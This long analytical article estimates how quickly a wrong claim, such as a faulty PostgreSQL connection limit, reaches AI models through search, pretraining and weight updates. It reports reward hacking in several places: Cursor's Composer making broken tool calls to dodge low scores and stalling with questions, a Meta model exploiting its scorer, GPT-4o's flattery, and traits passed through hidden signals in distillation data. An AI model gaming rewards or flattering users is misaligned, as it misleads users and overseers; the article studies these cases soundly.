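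Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases have new data. Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as its predecessor, but GPT-5.2's cutoff is 11 months later than GPT-5's. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the same of GPT-6 Astra, but adds that its description of the types and quantities of data also applies to later releases in that model's lifecycle. An outsider therefore can't tell from the name GPT-6.2 Astra whether the model has newer pretraining data than GPT-6 Astra.

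When a model's cutoff is unknown, its release date still limits how recent its pretraining data can be. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest card for Gemini 4 Argon October 13, 2026, which is 104 days after July 1. A page from July 1 could be in that model's pretraining data only if the release lag was under about three and a half months. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had lags that short, but most of the models in the table did not.

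### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

A model's stated cutoff is a single date, but its training data varies in age. Cheng and colleagues introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model has learned. They collected a version of each of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the text, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

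The training data for RedPajama, a family of open models, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, where a new collection still contains many old pages. Duplicate removal had also missed many near-copies, including some that differed only in spacing.

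Repeated data can shift a model's effective cutoff. Another set of models was trained on data that included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and their effective cutoff was also March 2020. Versions trained on the same data with duplicates removed had an earlier effective cutoff, because the remaining old copies then had more influence.

Text can also enter training data through copies on other sites. The training data for FalconRW, an open model, excluded every page on wikipedia.org, but the model still matched Wikipedia as it stood in about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles. Likewise, a how-to page on a company blog that blocks AI crawlers may still end up in training data if another site republishes it.

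The results were different for New York Times articles, each of which has one publication date. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended, as the stated cutoff would suggest. Like a news article, the how-to page has no older versions.

More recent models also have uneven knowledge before their cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have predicted, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for dates when the average score dropped.

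| Model | Stated cutoff | Average score by date of event |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 1.67 until November 2024, then a sharp fall |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, then 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | 0.72 until September 2023, then 0.19 |

Grok 4's stated cutoff was accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower on questions about events from its last two years of data than on those about earlier events, and GPT-OSS-120B scored poorly on events from the last nine months or so. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4's first drop reflects different phases of training. Refusals may explain part of it, since the model declined to answer 29% of the questions about events before the drop and 47% of those about the next period. Another possible cause is that people had had less time to write about recent events online, but this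 can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4's scores stayed high until its cutoff.

Asking a model for its own cutoff doesn't help. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

Some developers now acknowledge that a model's reliable knowledge can end before its training data does. Anthropic publishes both dates, which for Claude Haiku 4.5 are February 2025 and July 2025. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, 14 months before the stated cutoff.

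Training data can also be newer than the knowledge cutoff. Opus 5's cutoff is May 2026, but Anthropic used some data collected as late as July and says ClaudeBot's collection also ended that month. A page from early July could therefore be in the training data, though it probably is not.

Thin coverage before a cutoff affects the estimate in the same way as slow collection, so it can be included in c. For Haiku 4.5, the five-month gap between the two dates would raise c by up to that amount. For domains where Gemini's knowledge stops at January 2025, an estimate that starts from March 2026 would be more than a year too short. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, notes that coverage also varies by type of fact and by company. The best check is to ask the model about other facts from the same subject and period.

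### Why one page may leave no trace

Even if the how-to page is in the training data, the model may not learn the figure of 500. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that a model gradually forgets a fact between exposures to it. If the exposures are too far apart in training, the model may never retain enough to recall the fact.

A simplified calculation shows why the spacing matters. Let each exposure add one unit of memory, and let a share ρ of the total survive until the next exposure. After many exposures, the total approaches:

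1/(1 − ρ)

If only 10% survives each interval, the total never exceeds about 1.1, however long training continues. If 80% survives, it approaches 5. A model that needs three units to recall the fact would reach that total on the fifth exposure if 80% survives, but never if only 10% does. More pages with the same claim shorten the intervals and so raise ρ, the fraction that survives. Real forgetting follows a more complicated curve, and the threshold probably differs between facts, but a single page about an obscure setting is likely to leave the model below it.

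Other research also finds a strong effect of repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training data with how often OLMo, an open model, recalled them. The chance of correct recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews a series of studies where repetition reliably increased memorization and larger models needed fewer repetitions. The newest models may therefore pick up an error from fewer pages than the small models in many of these experiments.

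Whether a model learns a fact depends on more than how often the fact appears. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training and found that models kept learning some and forgetting others until the end. They learned the highest share of facts in the last part of the run. If this holds for large commercial models, they are more likely to retain facts from a page that happens to come up late in training than from one that comes up early.

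Filters and duplicate removal reduce the number of exposures. Suppose 40 sites carry the wrong limit, the company collects half of those pages, and half of the collected ones pass its filters. Duplicate removal would ideally cut the remaining ten pages to one if they are exact copies, but it may keep all ten if they are rewordings. A model may also learn the claim better from rewordings than from exact copies, because exact copies partly train it to repeat a particular passage. In the 2024 study of factual learning, removing duplicates helped models retain what they had generalized from the text.

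With the same made-up shares, a single page has only a one in four chance of being in the training data. If the page is included, the model still has to learn 500 from it despite all the pages that give the limit as 100. For a little-used add-on, there may be no correct pages to compete with, but the model would still have only one mention to learn from. A search tool can spread an error from a single page if nothing better is available, but pretraining is much more likely to spread errors that many pages repeat.

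### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

One error that appears to have taken the training route is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that sounds like a laboratory method. It began with a scanning error and a translation error, and no language model was involved at that stage. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced its history:

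| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950s | *Bacteriological Reviews* publishes two papers in columns; a later scan joins "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next |
| 2017 and 2019 | Two Iranian papers use the term in English, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot |
| 2020s | The term becomes more common |
| April 2025 | Google Scholar finds it in 22 papers |

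Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the term "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, consistently produced the term, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, completions with the term were 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely completion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. The researchers compared what they knew of the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

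The tests are good evidence that the term was in GPT-3's weights, since the model had no search tool, but weaker evidence of when it got there. Witzenberger told Freethink that the difference between GPT-3 and older models shows roughly when the term must have entered. But GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2 and had different training data, so the older models might not have learned the term even if it was already online.

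The delay is also hard to calculate. It was about three years if GPT-3 learned the term from the 2017 paper and about one year if the term came from the 2019 paper. If it came from the scans, the delay depends on when they went online and could be much longer. None of these figures would be a good estimate for a model released in 2026, when release lags are much shorter.

The case also doesn't show a complete loop from one model to the next. Authors who used AI tools may have put the term into new papers, and later models may have learned it from those papers. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could also have learned it from the same old scans and papers as GPT-3. Because the prompts came from the original papers, the results don't show how often a model would use the term in an ordinary answer.

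Comparing older and newer models is still a useful test for other errors. If the how-to page went up in March 2026, one could ask Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the connection limit many times with web search off. Fable 5's data ends in January, so if both models gave 500 equally often, the page would not be the cause. If only Fable 5.1 gave 500, the page or others like it would be a plausible source, though other training changes could also explain the difference.

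## Estimating the delay through fine-tuning and other updates

A company can change a model's weights without repeating pretraining, so errors don't always take months to spread through training. Some companies release new weights every few weeks, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released them several times a day. But these updates mostly train the model on model outputs and people's reactions to those outputs, and seldom directly on web pages. A bad habit can therefore spread much sooner than the wrong connection limit, which will usually still reach a model only through pretraining.

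### New post-training on an existing base model

Post-training covers everything a company does to a model's weights after pretraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can measure whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

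A company can repeat both steps on the same pretrained base. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. Some later gaps were shorter. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025, eight weeks after GPT-5 came out, with training on how to respond to people in distress. It announced GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, and changed the model's tone 13 days later. A company can also make this kind of change without training. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. OpenAI doesn't say whether the March change involved training.

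*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks, all built on Llama 3.1. For each version, the team selected recent conversations with users and had its models write several new replies to each. A separate model scored the replies, and the team kept the best one if its score was high enough. The team then trained the next version on these replies and on other data, such as safety examples.

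The how-to page can enter this process only indirectly. Suppose an instance finds the page with a search tool and tells a user that the limit is 500. If the company later trains on that conversation, the figure can reach the weights even if no training crawler collected the page. Meta's method makes this less likely because its models write new replies, so the old figure would remain only if it appeared earlier in the conversation or a new reply repeated it.

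Web text can also enter a model through continued pretraining, in which a company trains an existing model on more text before post-training. Cursor made its coding model Composer 2 this way, starting from a general-purpose model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If the additional text includes recent web pages, the pretraining formula still applies, but the interval between cutoffs may be shorter.

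### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One post-training update made GPT-4o flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt late at night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

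OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal probably rewarded flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The other changes included better use of memory and "fresher data", which OpenAI doesn't describe.

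This could happen without anyone publishing a flattering answer, because users' ratings of earlier versions' answers helped to shape the next version. The full delay is unknown because OpenAI doesn't give the dates of the ratings or the training. Only the last stage has a known length, since the rollout took two days.

### Why new weights affect every session at once

An error spreads through retrieval only when an instance searches, finds the page and accepts its claim. After a weight update, every instance running the new weights has the same flaw from its first word, whether or not it can search. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Those who used the default model got the new behavior without choosing it.

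As with a newly pretrained model, the affected share of sessions depends on how many use the new weights and how often those weights produce the error. If the new weights produce flattery in 20% of conversations and a company first gives them to 10% of its users, the flattery affects 2% of all conversations, rising to 20% after a full rollout. In the earlier ranking example of a popular question and a badly ranked page, only 0.3% of relevant sessions adopted the wrong limit (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3).

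The chance of an error can vary greatly by subject. A model that flatters people who ask for personal advice may behave normally when it configures a database.

### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025, when *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reported that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

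The training data is a record of which suggestions users accepted. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. A wrong suggestion that 40% of users accept receives an average reward of 0.15, while a correct one that only 20% accept receives −0.05. Because the reward measures acceptance, training corrects an error only if users notice it before accepting the suggestion.

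By 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly.

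Composer learned at least two bad habits from this process, not from web pages. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, so Composer learned to avoid low scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the second through monitoring and changed the reward.

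A habit may take many five-hour update cycles to become common. Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches of data to make progress. If each update made a habit 5% more frequent, it would take about 47 updates, or ten days, to go from 1% of sessions to 10%.

This kind of training could reinforce the wrong connection limit, because users may accept an edit before the error shows. They usually react to Composer's edits within an hour, but an application built on a limit of 500 may work until its first busy day. Cursor would record the accepted edit as a success. A few such cases among billions of tokens would hardly change the weights, so many users would have to accept the same wrong figure. The model would also have to produce that figure, for instance because its instances kept finding the how-to page.

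### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a company trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of its own model. Web text enters the student's training data only if the company adds it or the teacher repeats it. A teacher that has read the how-to page could write "500" in an answer, and the student could learn the figure from that answer.

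Collection can begin soon after the teacher's release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, was still collecting when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An error in the new model could therefore have entered MiniMax's training data within a day of release. MiniMax still had to train and release its own model, and Anthropic gives no dates for those stages, so we can't estimate the full delay from this case.

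A student model can also pick up traits that are not visible in its teacher's text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that didn't fit the number format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. After training, the copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Putting the same data in a model's context instead didn't change its preference.

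The effect almost always required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. It also occurred between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because they share a base model. A hidden trait is therefore most likely to spread when a company trains a new version on outputs from an older one with the same base. Cloud and colleagues tested preferences and harmful behavior rather than individual facts, so their results give no reason to expect a connection limit to spread through unrelated text.

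### Goblins in several generations of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew over several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI saw a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, released on March 5, 2026, and another with GPT-5.5.

The main source was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for this personality tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in them.

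The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the words also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI gives two reasons. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior outside the situation in which the behavior is rewarded. OpenAI also used outputs from a model that had learned the habit as supervised fine-tuning examples for later models, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

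The evidence for the reward signal is strong because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words. The evidence for the reused outputs is weaker. OpenAI found the words in the data but doesn't report training a model without those examples, so we don't know how much they contributed to the increase. The four months between the increases in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 roughly indicate how long such a habit takes to become more noticeable, but they don't measure the delay through reused outputs alone.

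OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. An error in one version's data can therefore appear in the next version even if the company discovers it in between.

### A customer's own fine-tuning

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a private version of a model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Training takes minutes or hours, depending on the amount of data. In the guide's sample job, training a small model on 1,700 tokens took about 15 minutes.

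The customer chooses the fine-tuning data, so it can include text published the same day. Suppose a software company turns its blog, including the faulty how-to page, into training examples for a help-desk chatbot. If it trains the model that afternoon, the chatbot may give users the page's limit of 500 the next morning. But one example may not be enough to override what the model learned about PostgreSQL in pretraining.

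Customers can also fine-tune on logged conversations or a larger model's outputs, which can introduce the error without anyone copying the page. Either way, the new weights affect only applications that use that private version. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users, but developers can still fine-tune open models on their own computers.

### What slows these updates

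Training is often only a small part of the delay. A company first has to choose its data, which can remove an error or make it less common. Meta filtered its conversations for privacy and safety, then removed many that were similar in meaning to others. If a thousand users had asked about the same connection limit, only a few of their conversations might have remained. Meta also limited any one chat character to 3% of the data, so even a very popular character with an odd habit could not dominate it.

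Meta then tested the new version, normally by giving it to about 10% of users for a week and comparing them with a similar group on the old version. A full release after such a test would take more than a week even if training took an hour. With a new version every five weeks, an error that appears at a random time comes 2.5 weeks before the next version on average. Adding the week of testing makes the mean delay at least 3.5 weeks, plus the time for data selection and training. Users in the test group get the new version a week before the full release.

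Tests can also miss the error. OpenAI checked the April 2025 version of GPT-4o with standard tests, safety tests, expert testers and a small user trial. The test results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some experts thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. A trial that measures how much users like a model is unlikely to reveal a habit they like, such as flattery, or a wrong database setting that causes no trouble for a month.

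Meta's twelfth version had a similar problem. The scoring model rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time on users' prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the scoring model. Active users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the trial. The team then began to treat a rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning, and investigating such a warning can delay a release.

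Staged release slows the spread of an error and gives the company time to notice the error. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. That kind of monitoring would not detect a wrong connection limit.

### Choosing the update cycle for a given error

An estimate of the delay should use the shortest update cycle in which the error both can enter the training data or earn a reward and is likely to remain after the company's selection. The table applies this rule to the wrong connection limit and to a habit such as flattery.

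| Kind of update | Documented time | How "500" could enter | How a habit could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training | About 2 to 10 weeks between updates | An example response or reused conversation contains it | Users or a scoring model prefer it |
| Distillation | Collection can begin within a day; full cycle unknown | The teacher writes it in an answer | The teacher has the habit |
| Reinforcement learning from live use | 1.5 to 5 hours per cycle | The model already suggests it, and many users accept it | The reward favors it |
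| Customer's fine-tuning | Minutes to hours for training | The customer includes it in the examples | The examples share it |

For a habit such as flattery, the estimate should begin with what the company rewards. If users' approval affects the reward, flattery can grow with every update, so the model's shortest update cycle is a reasonable starting point. The estimate should then allow for several cycles, because one update may change the habit only slightly.

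The delay for the connection limit depends on whether anyone has put "500" into a fine-tuning set. If a customer has, the delay for that customer's application may be less than a day. If an AI company has reused a conversation containing the figure, the delay may be a few weeks, though one conversation will probably have little effect. If there is no sign of either, the pretraining estimate of four to six months applies, however often the company updates the model.

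## Comparing the two routes in one calculation

With middle values for every stage, an instance first adopts the how-to page's wrong connection limit through retrieval about 4.5 days after publication. A new model that could have learned the limit in pretraining comes out after 138 to 204 days on average. But that model may stay in use for a year, so the error can still affect more sessions through retraining than through retrieval. The error can also multiply on either route if people keep publishing new pages that repeat it.

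### Time to the first wrong answer

The table adds up the average delays, in days. Documented values come from published dates or measurements, while assumed values are guesses that readers can replace.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling and indexing | 0.5 | 2 | 27 | High documented (IndexCheckr's average), others assumed |
| Extra wait if the tool reads only stored copies | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | Assumed |
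| Wait for a session that adopts the error | 0.03 | 2.5 | 33 | Assumed |
| Retrieval route, total | 0.5 | 4.5 | 64 | |
| Wait for the next training cutoff | 75 | 75 | 75 | Half of a documented gap of 150 days |
| Release lag | 63 | 96 | 129 | Low and high documented, middle is their midpoint |
| Training route, total to release | 138 | 171 | 204 | |

As in the ranking estimate, the wait for an adopting session is 1/(n × s × k × a), where n is the number of relevant sessions a day, s is the share that search, k is the share of searches that lead to the page, and a is the chance of adoption. The low and middle columns both use s = 0.4, k = 0.2 and a = 0.5, with n = 1,000 in the low column and n = 10 in the middle one. The high column repeats the earlier example, with n = 10 and k = 0.02.

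A k of 0.2 is a high estimate for a page that competes with PostgreSQL's own manual. If k is 0.02 and the other middle values stay the same, the wait for an adopting session rises from 2.5 days to 25 days, and the retrieval total rises to 27 days.

The adoption rate of 0.5 may also be too high. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates among three instances of Llama 3.3, one of which had received misinformation. When another instance disagreed with the misinformed one, it switched to the wrong answer in the next turn 22% to 34% of the time, depending on the questions and the turn. It switched to an ordinary peer's answer more often, 39% to 54% of the time. These instances had already given an answer, whereas an instance that looks up a connection limit may not have one, so the debates are a better guide to a well-known setting than to an obscure one.

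The training figures have firmer support. By Anthropic's dates, the cutoffs of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are 150 days apart if we count from the end of each month, and the models were released 129 and 63 days after their cutoffs. OpenAI's latest two cutoffs were also 150 days apart, and GPT-6 Astra was released 126 days after its cutoff. The estimate still assumes that the next gap between cutoffs will be like the last one and that the company collects the page before the next cutoff. It is longer than the earlier estimate of four months for Anthropic because it uses only the Fable models' cutoffs and not those of the Opus models.

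The release lag could grow again if stronger models need more testing. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking ability might reach a level the company classes as critical.

On the retrieval route, the wait for an adopting session is the most uncertain stage, ranging from about 36 minutes to 33 days. It makes up just over half of both the middle and the high totals. Crawling is the longest stage only when many people ask the question, as in the low column. On the training route, the release lag and the wait for the cutoff are similar in length, and no choice of values makes either negligible.

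The slowest retrieval total is less than half the fastest training total, but both totals are averages. A page posted the day before a cutoff could be in a released model 63 days later, about as soon as in the slow retrieval case, while one posted the day after could take 279 days (150 + 129). If a customer fine-tunes a private model on the page, that model can give the wrong limit within a day.

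If half of the ten daily sessions use the new model and it gives the wrong limit 1% of the time, the first wrong answer comes an average of 20 days after release. This delay brings the middle training total to 191 days, about 42 times the middle total for retrieval.

### Why the slower route can have the larger effect

One way to compare total effects is to multiply the share of relevant sessions affected by the number of days the effect lasts. With the middle values, retrieval affects 4% of relevant sessions (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the page stays in the search results for 30 days, the total is 1.2 days' worth of relevant sessions, or 12 wrong answers at ten relevant sessions a day.

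Now suppose a model has learned the error, gives it in 1% of relevant answers and serves half of the relevant sessions for 365 days. The total is 1.8 days' worth (0.01 × 0.5 × 365), or about 18 wrong answers. The 1% and the half are assumptions, and only the 365 days is documented. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, a year after its release, and set the same one-year minimum for Fable 5. A model can remain available long after most people have stopped using it, so half of all sessions for a full year is probably too high for any single model.

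The comparison is close enough that changing one assumption can reverse it:

| Assumption changed | Retrieval (days' worth) | Training (days' worth) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| k is 0.02 instead of 0.2 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| The page stays in the results for a year | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| The model has a one in ten chance of learning the error | 1.2 | 0.18 on average |

The last row matters most for a single how-to page, which will often leave no trace in a model. Training has the larger expected effect only if the model has at least a two in three chance of learning the error (1.2/1.8). A chance that high is implausible for one page but possible for a mistake that appears on hundreds of pages. Time in the search results matters as much, because a page that stays there for more than 46 days does more damage than the model, even if the model is certain to learn the error.

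The training route also catches up slowly. It adds 0.005 days' worth per day after release, so it takes 240 days to reach the retrieval route's 1.2, which in the middle case is 411 days after the blog posted the page. Someone who counted wrong answers six months after the page was posted would find almost all of them on the retrieval route.

### Repeated cycles and doubling time

So far the error has come from one page. Over repeated cycles, its spread also depends on R, the average number of new faulty publications that each faulty publication causes. *IPSR Model* (2025) applies the same measure to rumors among people. It counts the new spreaders that one spreader produces when nobody else has heard the rumor yet, so R is highest at the start.

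If each cycle takes T days and multiplies the number of new faulty pages by R, then:

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

Here ln is the natural logarithm. All the values of T and R in this table are assumed:

| Route | T (days) | R | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 4 | 1.2 | 15 days |
| Retrieval | 4 | 1.05 | 57 days |
| Training | 180 | 10 | 54 days |
| Retrieval | 4 | 0.8 | Never doubles |

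Errors can grow faster through retrieval than through training, even with a far smaller R, because 45 retrieval cycles fit into one training cycle. The growth rates are equal when R for retrieval is 10^(4/180), or about 1.05. Errors grow faster through retrieval above that value and more slowly between 1 and 1.05.

With an R of 0.8, the error dies out, because the first page causes 0.8 new pages on average, those cause 0.64, and so on. The total, including the first page, averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 pages. A shorter cycle only makes these pages appear sooner.

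The formula is easy to misuse because T is the average time from a page to all the new pages it causes, which is longer than the time to the first one. If the how-to page enters the index after two days and then causes new pages evenly over the next 30, T is about 17 days and the doubling time at an R of 1.2 is about 65 days. Similarly, if a model's errors are spread over a year of use, T for training rises to about 350 days and the doubling time to about 105 days. A T of 4 days suits an error that people ask about and repost at once, as with Grok's surname.

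The training figure also averages out a sudden jump. The error stays the same for months, and then a release can multiply it tenfold within weeks.

### What raises and lowers R

On the retrieval route, R is the number of adoptions that a page causes multiplied by the share of those that end up in a new publication:

R = n × s × k × a × D × w

D is the number of days the page stays in the results, and w is the chance that somebody publishes the error after an instance adopts it. With the middle values, the page causes 12 adoptions in 30 days. R is 1.2 if people publish one in ten of those, but if they publish only one in twenty, R is 0.6 and the error dies out. Most people who ask for help with a database never post the configuration, so w could easily be far below one in twenty.

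Checks before publication lower w, but they can let most errors through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for titles that don't exist. They estimated how many of these titles language models had invented from how far the rate rose above its level before the models were widely used. By their estimate, 78.8% of nonexistent references got past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv. In a separate sample of preprints from bioRxiv, 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the journal version. A check that lets through 78.8% of errors would reduce an R of 1.2 to 0.95, which is enough to stop the growth, but it would reduce an R of 1.5 only to about 1.2.

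Careless copying raises w. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5% of 94 surveyed researchers admitted pasting reference entries into their papers without checking them.

Ranking and competing pages affect k and a. R is higher in a data void and lower when an instance also opens the official manual. A ranker that filters out bad pages, as the language model did in Yu and colleagues' experiment, lowers k. Yu and colleagues also suggest screening pages before they enter the index, for instance by flagging fluent text that cites few sources, but they didn't test this.

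R also falls as the error spreads, because faulty pages share the same searches. In the example, one page gets 20% of the searches, so five similar pages could take all of them. After that, ten sessions a day can produce at most 0.2 new faulty pages a day (10 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1), however many already exist. The number of faulty pages would double at first, but growth would then level off at about six new pages a month. The doubling time therefore describes only the early spread of an error on an uncommon question.

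On the training route, R may not even be roughly constant. A single page will probably have no effect on the model, so its R is close to zero, while a hundred pages together might cause an error that the model repeats for a year. An R of 10 is a high estimate in any case. At ten sessions a day, the model in the earlier example gives about 18 wrong answers in a year. If people publish a tenth of them, that adds fewer than two new pages.

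### Measurements that come close to R

There is no known measured value of R for ordinary model errors on either route. The nearest figures concern other kinds of spread.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents. They tracked mentions of tools and techniques, such as GitHub or automated trading, in 370,737 posts from the site's first 12 days. Mentions doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours, and the estimates of R ranged from 1.26 to 3.53. But the formula they used was:

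R = 1/(1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that mentioned a given kind of tool. Any f above zero gives an R above 1, so the formula could never have shown that something was dying out. The result also depends heavily on which agents are counted. The highest estimate, 3.53, comes from an f of 71.7% among agents that mentioned at least one of the tools. When Zerhoudi and colleagues included all agents on the site, the highest value was only 1.39.

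Their timing test gives better evidence of spread. They shuffled the times of the mentions 1,000 times and found that chance was unlikely to explain the real pattern for most kinds of tool, but could explain it for risky ones such as exploits. But agents with similar instructions may have raised the same subjects independently. Also, a mention of GitHub is not an error, and the agents were reading a shared site rather than searching the web, so the 12-hour doubling time can't be applied to the how-to page.

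*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a simulation of planted text passing between agents. R fell below 1 as unexposed agents ran out, but the simulation measured time in steps, not days.

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations in papers published at eight computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 and confirmed 739 as invalid. The most common one, a wrong title for a paper about a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. The ten repeated titles they list appeared 48 times in total. If each title had one original and the rest were copies, 38 of the 739 invalid citations were copies, which implies an R of about 0.05.

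This estimate is very crude. It misses copies in other venues and any repeated titles that the list leaves out. It also counts copying by people, and some of the repeats may not be copies. Xu and colleagues traced the AugMix title to the citation button on OpenReview, a peer-review site, so many of the 16 papers may have taken the error from there instead of from one another. Still, the estimate suggests that most published errors of this kind had few visible copies.

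Repeated errors can also be hard to count because repetition can make them look real. Zhao and colleagues treated a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented title that enough authors had copied would have passed their test. A person or model instance that checks a claim by counting the pages that repeat it can make the same mistake.

### The "RAG Collapse" simulations

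*RAG Collapse*, an August 2026 paper by Druck and Smith, is the most direct test of what happens when a model repeatedly reads its own published answers. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model search results to answer from. Each simulation began with a question and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in answering it. In every round, the model gave ten answers, and articles based on one or more of them became references for the next round.

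Druck and Smith did this in three ways. In Replace All, self-written articles replaced every reference in each round. In Replace One, they replaced one reference per round. In Search, the new articles joined the original pages in a pool, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages.

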